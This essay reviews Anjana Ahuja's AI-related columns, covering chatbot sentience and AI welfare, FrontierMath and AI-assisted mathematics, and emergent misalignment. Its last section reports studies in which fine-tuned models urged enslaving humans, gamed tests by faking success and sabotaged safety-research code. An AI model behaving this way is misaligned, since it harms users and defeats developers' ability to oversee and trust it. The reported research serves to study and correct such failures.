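Ahuja worries more about the illusion of sentience. In 2022 Google fired an engineer who had said he believed its chatbot showed signs of sentience, and Anthropic was training its model to have traits such as thoughtfulness. She argues that people who see such a machine as a companion may give it the care they owe one another. She ends by saying she worries less about machines that might come to feel than about "human minds losing the capacity to care".

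Seth worries about an error that is improbable but would be terrible, while Ahuja worries about a milder one that may already be happening. Her view depends on care being limited, so that caring about a chatbot leaves less for friends. That may be true of someone who talks to a chatbot all evening, but it is less obvious as a general rule, since people who dote on their dogs do not seem to care less about their children. The history of animal welfare, which she recounts without objection, also counts against her view, because the harmful mistake there was to care too little.

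Anthropic has since gone furthest on AI welfare. It has worked with Eleos to interview its model, Claude, about its preferences and well-being, and in 2025 it gave some versions of Claude the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. Robert Long, who runs Eleos, accepts that a model's reports about itself are weak evidence but thinks they are worth collecting. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* likens the interviews to a pastry chef asking a croissant whether it is flaky. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants companies to go in the opposite direction. In *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits* (2026), he called for design norms and laws to stop people mistaking AI agents for sentient beings, a danger close to the one Ahuja had described.

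## AI columns in 2025 and 2026

AI takes up a small part of Ahuja's column. QOSHE, a website that lists newspaper columns by author, has 47 of hers from 8 January 2025 to 25 February 2026, and only three mention AI in the headline or summary. Six name Donald Trump, his Maga movement, Elon Musk or the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

Counting AI columns by their headlines probably gives a slightly low total. In May 2025, for instance, Ahuja wrote about a prize for research on communicating with animals, a field that relies heavily on machine learning. But even with three or four more columns counted, AI would still be a minor subject in her work.

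In late 2025 Ahuja told The Oxford Blue, "I try not to write about AI three weeks in a row." The three columns in the listing came out 12 and 15 weeks apart, well within that limit. She finds subjects on the radio, in journals and in her email, and she may have been thinking of how many AI stories reach her that way.

QOSHE's page on AI lists 44 Financial Times commentary pieces from 4 March to 17 June 2026, about three a week. The page omits authors' names, but some of the pieces may be Ahuja's. She was still a columnist at the paper that June, when the science journalist Helen Pearson thanked her for recommending Pearson's book *Beyond Belief*.

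The latest of the three, from 18 December 2025, is about putting AI data centres in space, which Ahuja thought would bring "a host of problems". One obvious problem is heat. A data centre on the ground can use air or water to carry heat away, but one in space has to radiate all of it. A flat panel at 27°C radiates at most about 460 watts per square metre from each face, so a one-megawatt centre, which is small by current standards, would need at least 1,100 square metres of panel, even with both faces radiating and no sunlight warming them.

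### The Fields Medal column

In *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?*, published on 11 June 2025, Ahuja asked whether AI could produce mathematics of Fields Medal standard, and what would happen to the profession if it did. The medal goes every four years to up to four mathematicians under 40.

Her main source was Yang-Hui He, a fellow of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences who works on algebraic geometry and string theory. In mid-May he had spent a weekend in Berkeley, California, as a guest of Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Epoch wanted new problems for FrontierMath, its unpublished mathematics test for AI models.

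Epoch had started FrontierMath the previous autumn, paying mathematicians up to $1,000 for each original problem with a full solution. It sorted the problems into three tiers of difficulty, including undergraduate and research level. Contributors sent them through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to keep them out of training data, because a model could repeat an answer it had already seen without being able to solve the problem. By April 2025, an OpenAI model had solved about a fifth of the problems, more than people had expected.

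The Berkeley meeting was for a fourth tier of problems, which would take leading academics weeks or months to solve working together. Thirty academics came and signed non-disclosure agreements. Epoch had lunch and dinner brought in, and He remembered needing a security card to visit the toilets.

OpenAI's o4-mini, the model they were trying to beat, solved some of the problems in minutes. It wrote short programs, used specialist software and, most impressively to He, found obscure papers that turned out to be critical. He told Ahuja it was like working with "a very, very good graduate student". In 2022, he said, ChatGPT could not find the tenth digit of seven divided by 13 (it is 4). Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia who also did paid work for Epoch, called the results "frightening".

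These were the impressions of people at an event, and Epoch had not yet published o4-mini's results on the 50 problems in the new tier. Those results would have needed careful reading anyway. He earned $1,500 for a problem that stumped the model. If Epoch mostly kept problems like that, o4-mini would score badly by design, and the tier would be more useful for measuring later models. With only 50 problems, luck would also affect the score. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving each problem would usually score between 10 and 30 per cent.

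FrontierMath also tests something narrower than the work that wins Fields Medals. A typical problem has a definite answer, often a large number, that a computer can check. A model can reach that answer through an educated guess it couldn't justify. Mathematicians have to prove their results, and Fields medallists have often invented the ideas that made the proof possible.

Ahuja also reported a dispute over FrontierMath's funding. In January 2025 Epoch apologised for not disclosing that OpenAI was funding it, which led people to suspect that OpenAI's models had an unfair advantage. Epoch said at the time that OpenAI had access to many of the problems but had agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch was withholding others. The withheld problems are a better safeguard than the promise, since a model that had learned the answers to the shared problems would do well on those and badly on the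 withheld ones. But they don't help contributors who would have wanted to know that OpenAI was funding the work.

Ahuja worried mostly about people. She imagined universities cutting back graduate programmes and closing departments, which would leave fewer mathematicians to win medals or work on unsolved problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. To her, a machine winning the medal still felt "reassuringly distant".

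### The Riemann hypothesis and the mathematicians

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, according to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026). In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface. He conjectured that the number could grow only very slightly faster than n.

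That August, Schneier on Security nevertheless said that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". By then, Anthropic had published only an attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the question. Philip Ball called it "the 'big one'" in The New World.

Bernhard Riemann put forward the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of a function now named after him, but it amounts to a statement about how regularly prime numbers occur. The number of primes up to x, written π(x), is close to the logarithmic integral li(x), which is the area under the curve 1/ln t up to x. The hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on how far apart the two can be:

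|π(x) − li(x)| < √x ln x / 8π, for every x from 2,657 upwards

(The π on the right is the ordinary 3.14159.) There are 78,498 primes below a million, and li(x) gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many but within the limit of about 550 at that point. Computers had checked enormous numbers of cases, but no amount of checking could rule out a failure further on.

Ahuja wrote that AI models could not "yet" tackle the hardest problems, which was true in June 2025. Seventeen months later, AI had helped prove the hypothesis she had chosen as her example of work for future mathematicians. The proof does not settle whether there will be fewer mathematicians, as she feared.

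He himself was hopeful a year after the column. In *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is augmenting human creativity in these subjects, not displacing it. Software can check a proof line by line, search for counterexamples and suggest intermediate steps, all of which help a person who has already chosen a problem. But they wrote five months before the Riemann proof, and partly about their own institute's work. AI could also help today's professors and still lead them to take on fewer students.

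*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) is closer to Ahuja's view. Terence Tao, who won a Fields Medal in 2006, and Tanya Klowden write that people question AI's rapid spread partly because it threatens the livelihoods of skilled people whom AI tools "appear to replace". The word "appear" is important because a university could close its mathematics department if its managers believed that AI could do the work, whether or not it could.

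Ahuja returned to the training of researchers on 20 November 2025, in a column headed "For scientists, the right questions are often the hardest", about an experimental Harvard course that teaches unsolved problems instead of settled knowledge. She told The Oxford Blue that the course interested her partly because it did not select students only for academic brilliance, and because it raised the question of how to train scientists "when machines can retrieve so much at the touch of a button".

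The results of 2026 make unsolved problems a less safe choice for students, because models can do more than retrieve what is already known and may solve a problem before the student does. The course could still be worthwhile, since students learn a good deal from failing at a hard problem and someone has to decide which questions are worth answering.

Ahuja had not been looking for departures at the top of mathematics, but there was one in 2026. Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal in Philadelphia in late July and announced a few hours later that he was joining OpenAI, The Atlas reported. One mathematics professor made a rude remark about the move off the record. Tsimerman has written extensively about his fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and said he would work on OpenAI's safety team.

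### Emergent misalignment

*How AI models can optimise for malice*, Ahuja's column of 3 September 2025, covered a safety problem called emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow bad task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. This training is called fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Companies routinely do this, for instance to make a general chatbot better at answering their customers.

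Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, made the discovery while studying how much language models can report about themselves. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. When asked, the fine-tuned models rated themselves low on security and also on alignment, meaning how well they fitted human values.

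The researchers then asked questions that had nothing to do with code. GPT-4o now sometimes answered that AI should enslave or exterminate humans, that an unhappy wife could hire a hitman, or that Nazis would make good dinner guests. About one answer in five was like this, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none. That figure comes from eight questions the researchers selected. On a larger set they fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, which Ahuja does not mention.

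Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed normal, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the change. Models also stayed normal when the training examples contained the same insecure code but showed the user requesting it for a computer security class. This suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code.

The team also compared the result with jailbreaking, which makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. A jailbroken model will often explain how to make a weapon if someone asks. The insecure-code model refused to give a recipe for napalm, as Ahuja reports, but volunteered violent advice to someone who only wanted to make money quickly.

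Fine-tuning adjusts a model to make the example answers more probable, and the process involves no mention of Nazis. The headline's "optimise for malice" is therefore a little misleading, because the training optimised the model to write insecure code. OpenAI uses "personas" to explain how malice came with it. A language model has learned from text by and about all sorts of people, and it can write like many of them. Fine-tuning on bad answers seems to make one unpleasant character, which OpenAI calls a "bad boy persona", more prominent everywhere.

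Some simple arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose a model can write as a helper or as a villain, and the odds start at a million to one against the villain. Suppose also that a villain is ten times as likely as a helper to hide a security hole in someone's code. Each example then multiplies the odds by ten:

odds after n examples = starting odds × 10ⁿ

After six examples, the villain is as likely as the helper. But if the user has asked for insecure code for a class, a helper would supply it as readily as a villain, so the examples don't change the odds. Real fine-tuning is much messier, and after 6,000 examples GPT-4o still answered acceptably about four times in five. Still, the sketch explains the difference between the two sets of insecure code.

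OpenAI's researchers had more direct evidence. They compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern that was also strong when the model read the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model give more bad answers, and weakening it led to fewer. Introducing an interview with Evans, Zershaaneh Qureshi describes a similar discovery by Evans's team as a "dial" for how evil a model is.

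Training data other than computer code also produced the effect. OpenAI trained a chatbot on wrong information about car maintenance, and it then suggested robbing a bank and setting up a Ponzi scheme. Betley's team used lists of numbers with ugly associations, such as 666 and 1488, although the bad answers then appeared mainly when a question was laid out like the training examples. Anna Soligo of Imperial College London and colleagues used poor medical and financial advice. Their models gave bad answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Researchers without large budgets can study a model of that size, which is tiny compared with commercial chatbots.

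Before publishing, Betley's team asked AI experts whether they could predict the result, and none did. Evans told Ahuja he first thought the result was probably a mistake. Soligo concluded that researchers do not understand these models well enough to foresee other dangerous changes in their behaviour. This is the best-supported point in the column because it depends only on the result being unexpected, not on how often the models gave bad answers.

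Ahuja goes further, writing that current safety protocols "cannot reliably prevent digital assistants from going rogue". The experiments do show that later fine-tuning can undo a company's safety training, even when the fine-tuning has no obvious connection to safety. That matters to any business that adapts a model using data it has not checked. But in each experiment researchers chose bad data on purpose, and ordinary ChatGPT users are not talking to a model trained on sabotaged code. OpenAI also found that a few hundred good examples were enough to reverse the damage. Ahuja mentions this only briefly, reporting the company's statement that retraining can steer a model "back towards virtue".

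Betley and colleagues published a fuller account in *Nature* in January 2026, reporting that some models gave bad answers in as many as half of cases. The effect was generally stronger in more capable models, which makes it less likely to disappear as models improve. Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer at Victoria University of Wellington, told New Zealand's Science Media Centre that the research added to the evidence that language models can behave in unpredictable or dangerous ways (*"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI*).

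Stronger support for Ahuja's claim had come from Anthropic in November 2025. Its researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a test report success when the program had not worked. They had told the model about ways to cheat but did not train it to do anything worse, yet it sabotaged code for safety research in about 12 per cent of trials. Developers try to prevent such cheating, but it happens in ordinary training, so the problem could arise without anyone choosing malicious data.

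Anthropic also found a partial remedy. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The request for insecure code for a class had worked in the same way. But developers can use this remedy only against kinds of cheating they have anticipated, and emergent misalignment surprised everyone the researchers had asked.

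Even a low failure rate would matter because so many people use chatbots. In the interview with Qureshi, Evans imagined a billion people using ChatGPT each month with a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously misaligned behaviour, which would affect a million of them. The one-in-a-thousand rate is his illustration, not a measurement. Rates from the fine-tuning experiments are no substitute, because they come from models that researchers had deliberately corrupted.
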